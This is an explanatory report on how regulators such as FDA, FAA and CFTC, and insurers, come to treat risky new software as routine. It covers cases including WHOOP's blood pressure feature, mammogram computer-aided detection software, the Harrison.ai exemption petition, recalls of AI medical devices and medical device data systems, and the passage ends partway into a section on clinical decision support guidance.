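# How risky new software comes to be treated as an ordinary product in regulation and insurance

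## What it means for a technology to become routine

Regulators and insurers often treat new software as a special case at first and as an ordinary product later. For a blood pressure feature on a fitness tracker, this change took eleven months. In July 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, sent a warning letter to WHOOP, whose wrist-worn tracker gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. In that letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025), FDA took the position that the feature was a medical device on sale without authorisation and that estimating blood pressure is "not a low-risk function". In June 2026 the same official closed the case in a second letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026). FDA did not intend to enforce the device rules against the feature in its modified form.

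Between the two letters, WHOOP had changed the product and its labelling, and FDA had rewritten its policy on wellness products, though the statute had not changed. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) gives the example of a wrist-worn product that reports blood pressure alongside sleep and pulse, and counts it as low risk if the blood pressure values are validated and the maker claims no medical use. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FDA's 2026 Guidance on General Wellness Devices*, a law firm's note, FDA had still insisted in September 2025 that blood pressure devices need authorisation and fall outside the wellness policy.

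Special scrutiny means requirements that a regulator or insurer places on a technology, beyond those for ordinary products of its kind, because it is new or seems unusually risky. Routine treatment means applying the general rules, review routes and policy forms for ordinary products. Reclassification is any change, formal or informal, that moves a technology from special scrutiny to routine treatment or back. FDA uses "reclassification" more narrowly, for an order that moves a whole type of device between legal risk classes. FDA clearly reclassified WHOOP's feature in the wider sense, without issuing such an order.

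### The routes

Regulators have at least seven ways of making the move, and most of them do not carry the name.

- Moving a product to a lower risk class. FDA starts a device type that has no equivalent on the market in class III, which requires premarket approval (the strictest route, in which the maker must show safety and effectiveness before sale), and can move it down when new information shows that lighter controls are enough. FDA's *Reclassification* lists 43 moves between classes from 2013 to 2025, of which 33 went down and 10 went up.
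- Exempting a product from review. Many middle-class devices need 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold (the predicate). FDA can drop that step for a whole device type, and FDA's *Class I and Class II Device Exemptions* records that in July 2017 it did so for 336 product codes at once.
- Changing a legal definition. In December 2016 Congress removed software that encourages a healthy lifestyle, and has nothing to do with disease, from the statutory meaning of "device".
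- Announcing non-enforcement. Under enforcement discretion a regulator declares that it will not enforce a rule that still applies in law, which is what WHOOP received.
- Writing a one-off condition into the general rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a special condition, an extra safety standard for one aircraft model, when a design has a novel feature that the general rules did not foresee. If the same condition keeps recurring, the agency can turn it into a rule for everyone.
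- Delegating review to the maker. Delegation lets a company's own authorised staff make findings on the regulator's behalf, as Boeing's staff do when they certify newly built aircraft for the FAA.
- Dropping a proposed rule. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, proposed special rules for automated trading in 2015 and 2016, then abandoned them in CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020).

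The routes demand very different amounts of evidence. To move an already classified device type to a lower class, FDA must publish a proposed order with the scientific evidence behind it, convene an expert panel and consider public comments. To announce non-enforcement, it need only issue guidance, which does not bind the agency and which it can replace. *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, from the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, distinguishes lifestyle software unrelated to disease, which is outside the definition of a device, from wellness products that refer to a chronic disease, which depend on enforcement discretion. Ending the exemption for the first kind would take an act of Congress, while FDA could end it for the second by changing its policy.

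Reclassification also does not always mean fewer duties. Since 2009, beginning with the Boeing 787, the FAA has written special conditions requiring protection against hacking for each new large airliner design. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) proposed putting the same requirements into the agency's general standards, because case-by-case conditions could differ between projects and took up everyone's time. Applicants would have to do much the same work as before. European regulators completed the equivalent step in 2020. The blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported that the FAA had not sent a final rule for White House review by June 2026. That same month, the FAA issued another special condition, for new network connections on the Boeing 757-200.

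That condition, in the Federal Register's *Special Conditions* (2026), still describes the connections as a "novel or unusual design feature", seventeen years after the FAA first dealt with the problem. The FAA judges novelty against the technology its standards were written for, so a feature can be common in the industry and remain legally novel until someone amends the standards. Conversely, software that is new to the world can count as ordinary from its first day if it fits an existing category.

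Delegation is the easiest of these arrangements to see reversed. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 after two fatal crashes, according to FAA records. In 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production quality problems. It restored Boeing's authority for both aircraft, effective 20 July 2026, after an eight-month review. The review found Boeing's certification results comparable to those of the FAA's own inspections, according to AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*.

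### The insurance counterparts

Insurers use policy wording and price instead of risk classes and guidance documents. FDA presumes that an unfamiliar device needs the strictest review, whereas an insurer may already be covering an unfamiliar risk without having noticed.

Silent cover exists only because a policy neither includes nor excludes a new risk. For example, a factory's fire policy written before anyone connected machinery to a network covers fire damage and doesn't mention computers. If a hacker makes a machine overheat and the building burns down, the insurer may well have to pay for a risk it never considered or charged for.

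Once insurers notice a new software risk, they can add an exclusion, wording that removes a named kind of loss from cover. They usually do this with an endorsement, a standard text attached to the policy that adds, limits or removes cover. They can also sell affirmative cover, which names the risk and covers it, often up to a lower limit than the rest of the policy. If enough customers want that cover, it may grow into a separate line of business, with its own application forms, claims record and specialist underwriters (the staff who decide which risks to accept and at what price). In the last step, the ordinary policy includes the risk again and the ordinary premium pays for it. Insurers need not take these steps in order, and a risk can stay in its separate line indefinitely.

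The usual obstacle to a risk becoming routine is a lack of loss data. To set a price, an insurer needs to know roughly how often customers will claim and how much each claim will cost. A short record without claims is little help. If an insurer has covered 300 firms for a year and received no claims, the true claim rate could still be 1% a year, because a 1% rate would produce no claims in such a sample about one time in twenty. If the typical claim is $1 million, the fair premium could be anywhere from close to nothing to $10,000 per firm, before expenses. Software is especially difficult to price because its maker may have changed it substantially by the time the claims record is long enough to use.

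Plenty of data will not help an insurer if the losses arrive together. Suppose 10,000 firms each face a 1% yearly chance of losing $100,000. The average cost is $1,000 per firm, and an insurer that charges each firm $1,300 collects $13 million. If the losses are independent, about 100 firms will claim in a typical year and very rarely more than 130, so the premiums nearly always cover the claims. Now suppose all 10,000 firms run the same program, and the 1% is the chance of a fault that strikes them all. Each firm's risk and average cost are unchanged, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion, or about 77 years of premiums, in the remaining year.

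Selling more policies does not remove the risk that comes from correlated losses. If each customer's loss has variance σ² (a measure of how widely it varies around its average), and any two customers' losses have correlation ρ, the variance of the average loss across *n* customers is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). Adding customers shrinks (1 − ρ)/*n* towards zero but leaves ρ unchanged. Insurers can respond by setting low payout limits, excluding widespread events, or holding more capital and buying reinsurance (insurance for insurers), but these measures make the cover narrower or more expensive.

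### Oversight lost and oversight moved

When a technology becomes routine, some oversight may end, and some may shift to a different time or party. Four kinds of shift recur.

Regulators can shift oversight from before sale to after it. Under the U.S. Code's *Sec. 360c*, FDA must consider, even for the riskiest devices, whether relying on controls after sale would let it ask for less evidence of effectiveness before approval. Similarly, the maker of a device exempt from 510(k) clearance skips that review but must still meet FDA's other requirements, unless the rules for that device type waive them too.

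Oversight can move from the regulator to an exchange. The CFTC's proposed rules would have put certain trading firms under additional federal oversight. The commission withdrew them by a vote of three to two. On the same day, it voted four to one to propose that exchanges adopt principles for managing the risks of electronic trading "in lieu of direct federal oversight", according to *CFTC Cancels and Replaces Proposed Regulation AT*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

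Oversight can move to the maker, as with Boeing's certificates, or from law to contract, as when an insurer refuses to cover a firm that lacks certain security controls. Such a contract may be stricter than the rule it stands in for, but it binds only those who buy the insurance, and the insurer is concerned with the cost of its own claims, which may leave out harm to third parties.

Under FDA's wellness policy, becoming routine mostly means losing oversight. FDA does not intend to check whether low-risk wellness products comply with the rules on premarket review, registration, labelling, manufacturing quality, or the reporting of injuries and malfunctions. The reporting rules matter most if FDA later reconsiders the policy, because without reports it is less likely to learn that it set the policy's limits wrongly. It is not clear that anyone else takes over this oversight. The Consumer Product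 Safety Commission regulates ordinary household goods, but its authority over consumer products generally excludes anything that meets the legal definition of a device. FDA leaves room for the two agencies to consult, and it states that inclusion under the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

### The case for reclassification

Special scrutiny is expensive. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young medical device companies in which bringing a product through 510(k) clearance cost $24 million on average and delayed it by ten months, while premarket approval cost $75 million. Patients who would have benefited must wait longer, and small firms may never start.

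Regulators also scrutinize new devices more because little is known about them than because they have been shown to be dangerous. By law, one of the conditions for placing a device in class III is that "insufficient information exists" to show that lighter controls would be enough. People learn more about a device as it is used, and a rule that made sense without that information may stop making sense. In the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, FDA lists what it looks for before exempting a device type from 510(k) clearance. The device should have no significant history of misleading claims or inherent risks, and the characteristics that make it work safely should be well established. Users should be able to detect a change that matters before it causes harm, unless the change would not materially increase the risk. No likely change should put the device in a different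 class.

Software does not fit the test about detecting changes well, because an update can alter what a program does with no visible sign. FDA's proposals in that notice reflect this problem. They would exempt electronic stethoscopes only if they have no algorithms, sharps containers only if they contain no software, and powered breast pumps only if they lack any connection capable of updating their software. FDA does list some programs as exempt, such as a phone app that receives and displays readings from a glucose monitor.

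The best evidence that easing regulation can be beneficial is Rogers's analysis, which compares device types that FDA moved to a lower class between 1980 and 2015 with similar types that it did not move. After moves from class III to class II, patent filings and submissions to FDA rose by 140 to 315%, many more new firms entered, and serious adverse events did not rise significantly. After moves from class II to class I, the prices of outpatient procedures using the devices fell by 32%, and serious adverse events declined.

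In Rogers's explanation for the decline, oversight moved from FDA review to the courts. Makers of reviewed devices could defend themselves in court by pointing to their compliance with FDA's requirements. Once the review ended, they lost that defence, and the threat of lawsuits gave them a reason to take more care. The improvement was concentrated among larger firms, which fits this explanation because a small firm can escape a large judgment through bankruptcy. Where FDA reclassified a device type early, while people were still discovering how it could fail, risk could rise.

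Matthew Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, doubted parts of an earlier version of the study in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*. He pointed out that FDA's database of adverse events began to include new kinds of reports during the 1990s, when many of the moves to class I happened, which makes before-and-after comparisons hard to trust. He also thought the results for class III were unlikely to generalise, because the devices FDA chose to move down differ a good deal from those it left there. The findings are a limited guide to software, because every device type in the study existed before 1997 and the estimates concern improvements to established products.

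## Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms

Computer-aided detection software marks areas of a medical image that may show disease. On a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, it marks possible cancers, and a radiologist then decides whether the woman needs further tests. FDA approved the first such program in 1998 under its strictest rules. In 2015, researchers reported that the software brought no measurable benefit in ordinary US clinics. In 2020, FDA moved the whole device type to a less strictly regulated class.

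### Why the software started in class III

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by the controls they need, and FDA restated the definitions in the Federal Register (2025). A device belongs in class I if general controls are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective. These are basic duties for device makers, such as registering with FDA, labelling products truthfully and following manufacturing rules. A device belongs in class II if general controls are not enough but FDA knows enough about that type of device to write special controls, which can include performance standards, patient registries and monitoring after sale. A device belongs in class III if FDA lacks the information to say that general and special controls would be enough, and the device supports life, is of substantial importance in preventing harm to health, or may pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

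The law places every type of device that was not on sale before 28 May 1976 in class III by default, without FDA judging its risk. A product leaves class III only if FDA reclassifies its type or finds the product substantially equivalent to a predicate device that does not require premarket approval.

This last condition kept mammogram software in class III long after it had stopped being new. A second maker could not use the first maker's program as a predicate, so each company had to apply for premarket approval with its own evidence. By June 2018, FDA had approved eleven devices of this type, including some for ultrasound, chest X-rays and dental X-rays, according to its 2018 Federal Register proposal to reclassify them. Similar programs that marked lung nodules or colon polyps on CT scans avoided this process because they went into class II under an existing category for systems that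 store and transmit medical images.

To get 510(k) clearance, a maker only has to show that its device is equivalent to the predicate, which does not establish how much good the predicate does. FDA can partly make up for this with special controls, as it tried to do for mammogram software.

### Payment, spread and the missing benefit

FDA approved R2 Technology's M 1000 ImageChecker on 26 June 1998, but in 2001 radiologists still used such software for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms. Congress had by then required Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, to cover it, and in 2002 Medicare's administrators increased the payment. By 2008 radiologists were using the software for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Medicare paid roughly $7 per examination for it and many private insurers paid over $20, which came to more than $400 million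 a year.

The software had therefore become routine for clinics and insurers while FDA still held it to its strictest rules. Most of the early evidence in its favour came from laboratory studies, in which researchers checked whether a program marked the cancers on a selected set of images. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) examined whether the software helped in practice. They compared 495,818 digital screening mammograms that radiologists read with the software and 129,807 read without it, from 2003 to 2009. The images came from 323,973 women at 66 facilities. The researchers used cancer registries to identify the 3,159 women who were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of screening, or before their next screening if that came first.

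The two most important measures here are sensitivity, the share of cancers that the radiologist caught, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist correctly cleared. The table gives the estimates by Lehman and colleagues, with 95% confidence intervals for these two measures.

| Measure | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% (83.6–86.9) | 87.3% (84.5–89.7) |
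| Specificity | 91.6% (91.0–92.2) | 91.4% (90.6–92.0) |
| Cancers caught per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Invasive cancers caught per 1,000 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Cancers missed per 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Women called back per 100 | 8.7 | 9.1 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Radiologists using the software did find more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts (1.2 against 0.9 per 1,000), but not more invasive cancers. The results did not change when the researchers left out each radiologist's first year with the software, so a learning period does not explain them.

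The closest comparison comes from 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without it. Their sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. After adjustment for differences between the women, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high when the same radiologist used the software (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). For a radiologist with a sensitivity of 89.6% without the software, that ratio gives roughly 82% with it, and the ends of the interval give about 71% and 89%, so the data are consistent with anything from a large loss to almost none.

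Lehman and colleagues advised caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. It also rests on few cases, since these radiologists used the software for most of their work and read only 45,990 mammograms without it. At the study's average cancer rate, those mammograms would include about 230 cancers, of which the radiologists would have missed perhaps two dozen.

The software may plausibly fail to help, or even cause harm. On the most optimistic assumption, that it raises sensitivity by 20%, the researchers calculate that for every 1,000 women it would reveal about one extra cancer and place between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks that the radiologist has to dismiss. An earlier experiment they cite found that radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if the software had left it unmarked.

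The study was observational, and clinics may have used the software more often on difficult cases. The researchers adjusted for age and time since the last mammogram and found similar results at each level of breast density. This makes a difference in case difficulty less likely to explain the lack of benefit but doesn't rule it out. The results apply to software used from 2003 to 2009, and newer programs may do better or worse.

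### The 2020 order

The FDA took more than a decade to change the classification. It consulted an expert panel in 2008 and 2009, published guidance on testing in 2012, and then included the software in a general review of which class III devices still belonged in that class. In 2015 it announced that it was considering moving the software to class II, and nobody objected. It formally proposed the move in June 2018 and received two comments.

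FDA's final order, *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), took effect on 21 February 2020. The agency cited nearly 20 years of experience in regulating the devices. It had received no reports of harm or malfunction involving them in the previous ten years, and there had been only one recall, of a product that a company had distributed without approval. In the 2018 proposal, FDA had also compared the devices with the class II software for CT scans and chest X-rays, which had no recalls and, in the same ten years, no reports. FDA reasoned that because the safety records looked similar, the controls should be similar too.

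Makers now needed 510(k) clearance, the cheaper route, instead of premarket approval. They also had to meet special controls, which require them to describe the algorithm and its limitations and to present test results showing that radiologists perform better with the device than without it. The test images must include enough cases from important groups of patients to estimate performance in each. The labelling must explain how to read images with the software, which scanners are compatible, what training users need and when the software may fail.

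FDA still formally requires that the software benefit the person reading the mammogram. However, it accepted in the Federal Register proposal that a maker whose program has the same intended use as the predicate but different technology might need only to compare the two programs on the same set of images. Both kinds of test take place before sale, and good results in them had not predicted better cancer detection in clinics. The proposal's reference list includes two earlier studies of how the software affected screening, but not the one by Lehman and colleagues.

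One of the two commenters supported the change but asked for three more special controls. The first would have required makers to collect data after sale, when necessary, to check that performance in clinics was acceptable and compare it with the results submitted for clearance. The second would have required periodic retraining of clinicians, and the third a defined process for checking that the software kept working at its expected level. FDA declined all three. It thought the required labelling and training information was enough to prevent misuse, and that a specific quality-checking rule might duplicate its general manufacturing rules. On data collection, it said that it had never required studies after sale while the devices were in class III and had seen no sign that they were needed, but it kept its general power to order them.

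The last answer is weak. FDA had not asked makers to measure how the software performed after sale, and it then treated the lack of warning signs as a reason not to start asking. The strength of that evidence depends on whether anyone would have noticed and reported a failure.

### What ten years without reports can show

If a product causes a certain harm with probability *p* in each use, and uses are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. After *n* uses without harm, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that would produce such a record 5% of the time. Solving e^(−*np*) = 0.05 gives *np* = ln 20, or about 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*. The earlier example of the insurer with 300 clients and no claims uses the same rule.

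This bound assumes that every harm is reported. If only a share *r* of harms is reported, reports arrive at a rate of *p* × *r* per use, and a record without reports shows only that *p* × *r* is below 3/*n*. The upper bound on the harm rate *p* is then about 3/(*n* × *r*).

For mammogram software *n* is very large. Lehman and colleagues give figures that imply about 26 million US screening mammograms a year read with the software around 2012. A round 20 million a year would make 200 million in ten years. Here is what ten years without a report would rule out under different reporting rates:

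| Share of harms reported | Upper bound on harms per million uses |
|---|---|
| All | 0.015 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 150 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,500 |

In the study, radiologists missed 760 cancers per million examinations with the software and 620 without it. The difference of 140 may be due to chance, but if it were real, it would mean about 2,800 additional missed cancers a year across 20 million examinations. If one in 10,000 of these were reported, FDA could expect about three reports in a decade and would have a 6% chance of receiving none. If one in 100,000 were reported, FDA would probably receive none. Having no reports would be compatible even with the software having caused every missed cancer in the study.

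The real reporting rate is unknown, but there are good reasons to expect it to be very low. A missed cancer usually comes to light months later. The radiologist made the decision, and the software only failed to place a mark, which its labelling warns can happen. No one can tell from a single case whether the radiologist would have caught the cancer without the software, so Lehman and colleagues had to compare large groups to look for an effect. Reports also cannot show a lack of benefit, since nobody files one about a program that makes no difference.

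FDA made a similar point itself fifteen months after the order. In January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), proposed exempting 83 class II device types from 510(k) clearance, including software that detects disease on lung CT scans. HHS chose them solely on the basis of reports of deaths in FDA's adverse event database, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' note *HHS withdraws proposal to exempt 84 medical device types* (2021). Under the Biden administration, HHS and FDA withdrew the plan in April 2021, calling the proposed exemptions and their basis flawed. They found no evidence that HHS had consulted FDA, according to *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. In the withdrawal notice, quoted by the law firm Mintz (2021), FDA warned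 that adverse event data are inadequate on their own for judging safety and may provide "little or no information about effectiveness".

The 2020 order was better supported than the 2021 plan because FDA had also drawn on expert panels and years of reviewing applications. The order also kept the requirement for clearance. But the argument from an absence of evidence was equally weak in both.

### The petition to skip clearance

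In October 2025, the radiology software company Harrison.ai asked FDA to exempt four types of software from review: programs that detect suspicious areas, programs that help diagnose them, programs that do both, and programs that move urgent cases up the radiologist's queue. It asked for an exemption because software that analyses medical images remains a device by law, whereas some clinical decision software can fall outside the device rules altogether, on conditions that FDA revised in January 2026.

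Under the petition, a company with one earlier clearance for detection or diagnosis software could have launched later products of any of those three types without a new 510(k). A clearance for queue-sorting software would have allowed this only for later queue-sorting products. The existing special controls would have stayed in force. According to comments from the American College of Radiology (2026), the main US professional body for radiologists, the petition would also have required makers to monitor performance after sale, let clinics export the software's results, and supply only sites that trained their users.

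Harrison.ai mainly argued that US patients were missing out. Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reported the company's view that makers often offer only a limited version of their products in the United States because each new capability needs its own clearance. Radiologists elsewhere could use programs that check a chest X-ray for many conditions at once, while US radiologists got tools for single findings.

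The law treats a petition of this kind as granted if FDA does not answer it within 180 days. FDA refused the company's petition on 1 April 2026, less than three weeks before the deadline.

According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, FDA's central objection was that one clearance proves little about the next product. A clearance shows that a particular device is equivalent to a particular predicate, but not that its maker has mastered the methods needed for a different disease, type of image or group of patients. FDA also rejected the idea that detection and diagnosis software are interchangeable, because a program that scores a finding the radiologist has already picked out needs different tests from one that searches for findings. Under the exemption, the company would have assessed its own product's risk and decided how much monitoring it needed, and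 FDA would have had no mechanism for evaluating the plan.

The two sides disagreed most directly over whether users would notice a fault. One test for exempting a device is whether users can detect a change that matters before it causes harm. Harrison.ai argued that radiologists would, because they look at the images themselves. FDA replied that the radiologist often doesn't know the true answer in time. When software marks an area on a screening mammogram, often only a biopsy can show for certain whether the mark is right. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA 2026) added that such software may fail silently, through missed findings or delayed diagnoses instead of an obvious malfunction. The same difficulty makes a lack of adverse event reports uninformative, and FDA's position here is hard to reconcile with the weight it gave to that lack in 2020.

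To support its case, FDA reported that over several years it had put on hold every submission it eventually cleared under one product code for such software. The reasons always included problems with the testing methods or results, and many of the makers had earlier authorisations. Harrison.ai drew the opposite conclusion in its reply, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, arguing that if even experienced companies always fall short, the requirements themselves need a closer look.

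The figure fits both readings. If FDA's questions revealed programs that performed badly, the holds protected patients. If the questions mostly led to more paperwork for programs that then passed unchanged, the holds support the company's case. It would also help to know how often FDA puts other kinds of 510(k) submission on hold. Still, Harrison.ai was asking to skip the review that had raised these questions, and the figure undercuts its claim that an earlier clearance is a good sign the next product needs no check.

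FDA pointed to another option, the predetermined change control plan, in which a maker describes future updates in advance. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those updates without a new submission each time. Harrison.ai replied that the main obstacle is the evidence FDA demands, which these plans do not change. It favoured a suggestion from the public comments that makers should be able to rely mainly on tests of the software alone, instead of expensive studies in which many radiologists read the same cases with and without it. The College of Radiology also thought such reader studies might matter less if only doctors qualified to interpret the images used the software.

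The history of mammogram software counts against this proposal. The early programs did well at marking cancers on selected images, but qualified radiologists using them in clinics found no more cancers than before. Studies in which radiologists read images with the software may not predict clinical results either, since radiologists may behave differently in a test than in a busy clinic, but they at least measure how the radiologist and the software perform together, which is what patients depend on.

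Most of the more than 45 comments opposed the petition. The College of Radiology did not reject it outright, but warned that an exemption would shift the work of checking the software to clinics, which are not paid for it and often lack the staff. An exemption would also end the public summaries that FDA publishes with each 510(k) clearance, which are the main source of information for anyone choosing a product. If FDA did grant an exemption, the College wanted makers to take part in an independent national registry that would compare the software's performance across clinics. For exempt products, the registry would have supplied much of the post-sale data that FDA had declined to require in 2020.

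### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls can also reveal problems after clearance, because a maker can find a fault and start a recall even if no one has traced an injury to it. A recall may be a software fix or a warning to users, and the product may stay on the market. Two research teams have examined recalls of devices on the FDA's public list of AI-enabled products, most of which are for radiology.

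Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that makers had recalled 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices (6.3%) by November 2024. Some devices were recalled more than once, and 109 of the 182 recalls were for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of all recalls took place within a year of clearance, roughly double the share reported for 510(k) devices in general. Devices whose public FDA summaries reported no clinical validation, meaning no test on patient data, had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (interval 2.4 to 14.6).

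*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted 43 recalled devices among the 903 authorised by August 2024 (4.8%). Makers had recalled 13 of the 505 devices with a publicly reported clinical study (2.6%), 17 of the 218 without a study (7.8%) and 13 of the 180 with no information either way (7.2%).

Going by these raw figures, untested devices seem about three times as likely to be recalled, but the gap shrinks when Ren and colleagues allow for other differences. They estimated that, at any given time, the risk of recall for devices with missing information was 1.39 times that for devices with a study. Under their model, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.84 and 3.52 (the 95% credible interval), a range that includes 1, meaning no difference. Some of the shrinkage comes from their statistical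 method, which deliberately pulls weak effects towards no difference.

Hardware may be another part of the explanation. Makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with equipment, against 2.1% of software-only devices. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference, so their higher estimate for unvalidated devices may partly reflect it. Software-only devices may be safer, or their faults may be harder to notice than those of a machine that overheats or stops working.

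With so few recalls, more detailed predictions are very uncertain. Ren and colleagues estimated a 49% chance of a recall within a year, with a credible interval from 10% to 98%, for a typical radiology device that had no clinical study and whose maker had published a safety notice in Europe about problems with its use. Lee and colleagues had only short follow-up for devices cleared after 2022, and could not count faults that makers fixed through ordinary software updates without calling them recalls. Nearly all the AI devices on the market came through the 510(k) route, so neither team could test whether premarket approval would have prevented any of the recalls.

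## Software that stores medical data or advises clinicians

The recall studies count only AI products that FDA oversees as devices. They leave out much other medical software because Congress has removed it from the legal definition of a device or FDA has announced that it will not enforce the device rules against it. Both have happened to medical device data systems, which carry readings from one machine to another, and to clinical decision support, which advises doctors and nurses.

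### Medical device data systems

A medical device data system moves or shows readings from medical devices without changing them. For example, it might collect a patient's carbon dioxide readings from a ventilator and send them to the hospital's records. FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Device Data Systems* (2011), the final rule that created the category, defined it narrowly. The software may transfer, store or display data, or convert them between formats by a preset rule. It may not analyse the data, sound an alarm about the patient or control another device. It may pass a command along to an infusion pump but may not originate one. Software that turned a column of numbers into a graph fell outside the category.

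These systems began in class III, as mammogram software did, because no equivalent had been on sale before May 1976. Applying for premarket approval could cost a maker $1 million, plus a fee that was $236,298 in 2011. FDA thought approval unnecessary for such simple products and did not demand it, so few rules applied in practice although the systems were legally subject to the strictest ones.

In February 2011 FDA moved the systems to class I and exempted them from 510(k) clearance. FDA called the rule deregulatory and said it created no new burdens, because the basic duties of class I had always applied to class III devices. But FDA had not been enforcing those duties either, and the rule set deadlines for meeting them. Makers had to register by mid-May 2011. By 18 April 2012 they needed a procedure for reporting deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to FDA, and a quality system,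 meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting the product.

The FDA expected most firms to adapt their existing procedures for $20,000 or less. A firm with no quality system might also have to hire someone to run one, at $143,000 a year according to public comments. With the $2,179 registration fee, its first year could cost about $165,000. That was over $1 million less than the cost of complying with the law as written, but it was still a large new expense compared with what the firm had actually been doing.

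FDA's rule treated a hospital as a manufacturer if it wrote its own software to link devices to patient records or modified a purchased system beyond the seller's specifications. A hospital that bought a data system and followed the instructions had no extra duties. Commenters asked for 18 to 24 months to comply, since many hospitals would be creating their procedures from scratch. FDA allowed 12 months from the date the rule took effect, but agreed not to apply its design rules to existing products until someone changed them.

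FDA also had little idea how many makers there were. It had asked for information on the size of the industry and received none. It conceded that it could not be sure every firm had quality measures, because firms had not had to register. When it extended the 510(k) exemption to systems for patients to use at home, it relied on the absence of reported adverse events, though it acknowledged that makers might not have been fully meeting their duty to report.

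FDA justified class I mainly by pointing to the quality system rules. It saw the chief danger as faulty software that lost or garbled readings and so led to the wrong treatment, which good design procedures would guard against. On 9 February 2015, less than three years after the compliance deadline, FDA announced that it would stop enforcing those rules and all the others for data systems. *FDA Issues Final Guidance Eliminating Regulatory Controls on Medical Device Data Systems* (2015), a note from the law firm Ropes & Gray, warned makers to classify their products carefully, since classification as a data system now removed a product from FDA's requirements altogether. A later version of the policy, FDA's *Medical Device Data Systems, Medical Image Storage Devices* (2022), cited the low risk to patients, the agency's experience since 2011 and the importance of these products to digital health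 as reasons for the decision, but gave no figures on failures.

Congress went further in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Device Classification Regulations* (2021) lists the five kinds of software function that the Act removed from the definition of a device: administrative support for health facilities, encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, the transfer, storage and display of device data, and some clinical decision support. The Act did not remove hardware, so a program that stores blood pressure readings is not a device, but a purpose-built box that does the same job still is, although FDA does not enforce its device requirements for the box.

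| Period | Status of data systems in law | What FDA enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2011 | Class III | Little; no premarket approval |
| 2011 to February 2015 | Class I, exempt from 510(k) clearance | Registration, then quality systems and injury reports |
| February 2015 to December 2016 | Class I | Nothing |
| Since December 2016 | Software: not a device. Hardware: class I | Nothing |

The category has also grown. In 2011 FDA excluded any system for active patient monitoring, where staff rely on the data to act immediately. FDA now accepts that software that only transfers or displays such data can fall outside the device definition, but software that generates alarms is still a device.

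### The conditions for decision software

Clinical decision support ranges from warnings about drug interactions to suggested diagnoses, and Congress excluded only part of it. To be excluded, a software function must meet all four of the Act's conditions, which FDA sets out in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

- **Data:** it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as a heart monitor.
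- **Information:** it displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and guidelines.
- **Recommendation:** it supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- **Review:** it lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

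Software that gives the same advice to patients or their carers remains a device. Any decision software risky enough to meet the legal test for class III also remains a device.

The data and information conditions depend on the type of input, and similar inputs can be classified differently. FDA counts one blood glucose result from a laboratory as medical information, but counts the readings of a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. A program that suggests next steps from the laboratory result can therefore fall outside the device rules, while one that checks the monitor's output every 30 minutes for low blood sugar cannot.

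### Automation bias and the 2022 guidance

The recommendation condition does not mention how many options the software must offer or how quickly the clinician must act. FDA added both points by interpretation. It published draft guidance in December 2017 and September 2019 and the final version in September 2022. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's note *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, the final version dropped a promise of enforcement discretion based on risk and may have brought under regulation many products that FDA would have left alone under the 2019 draft.

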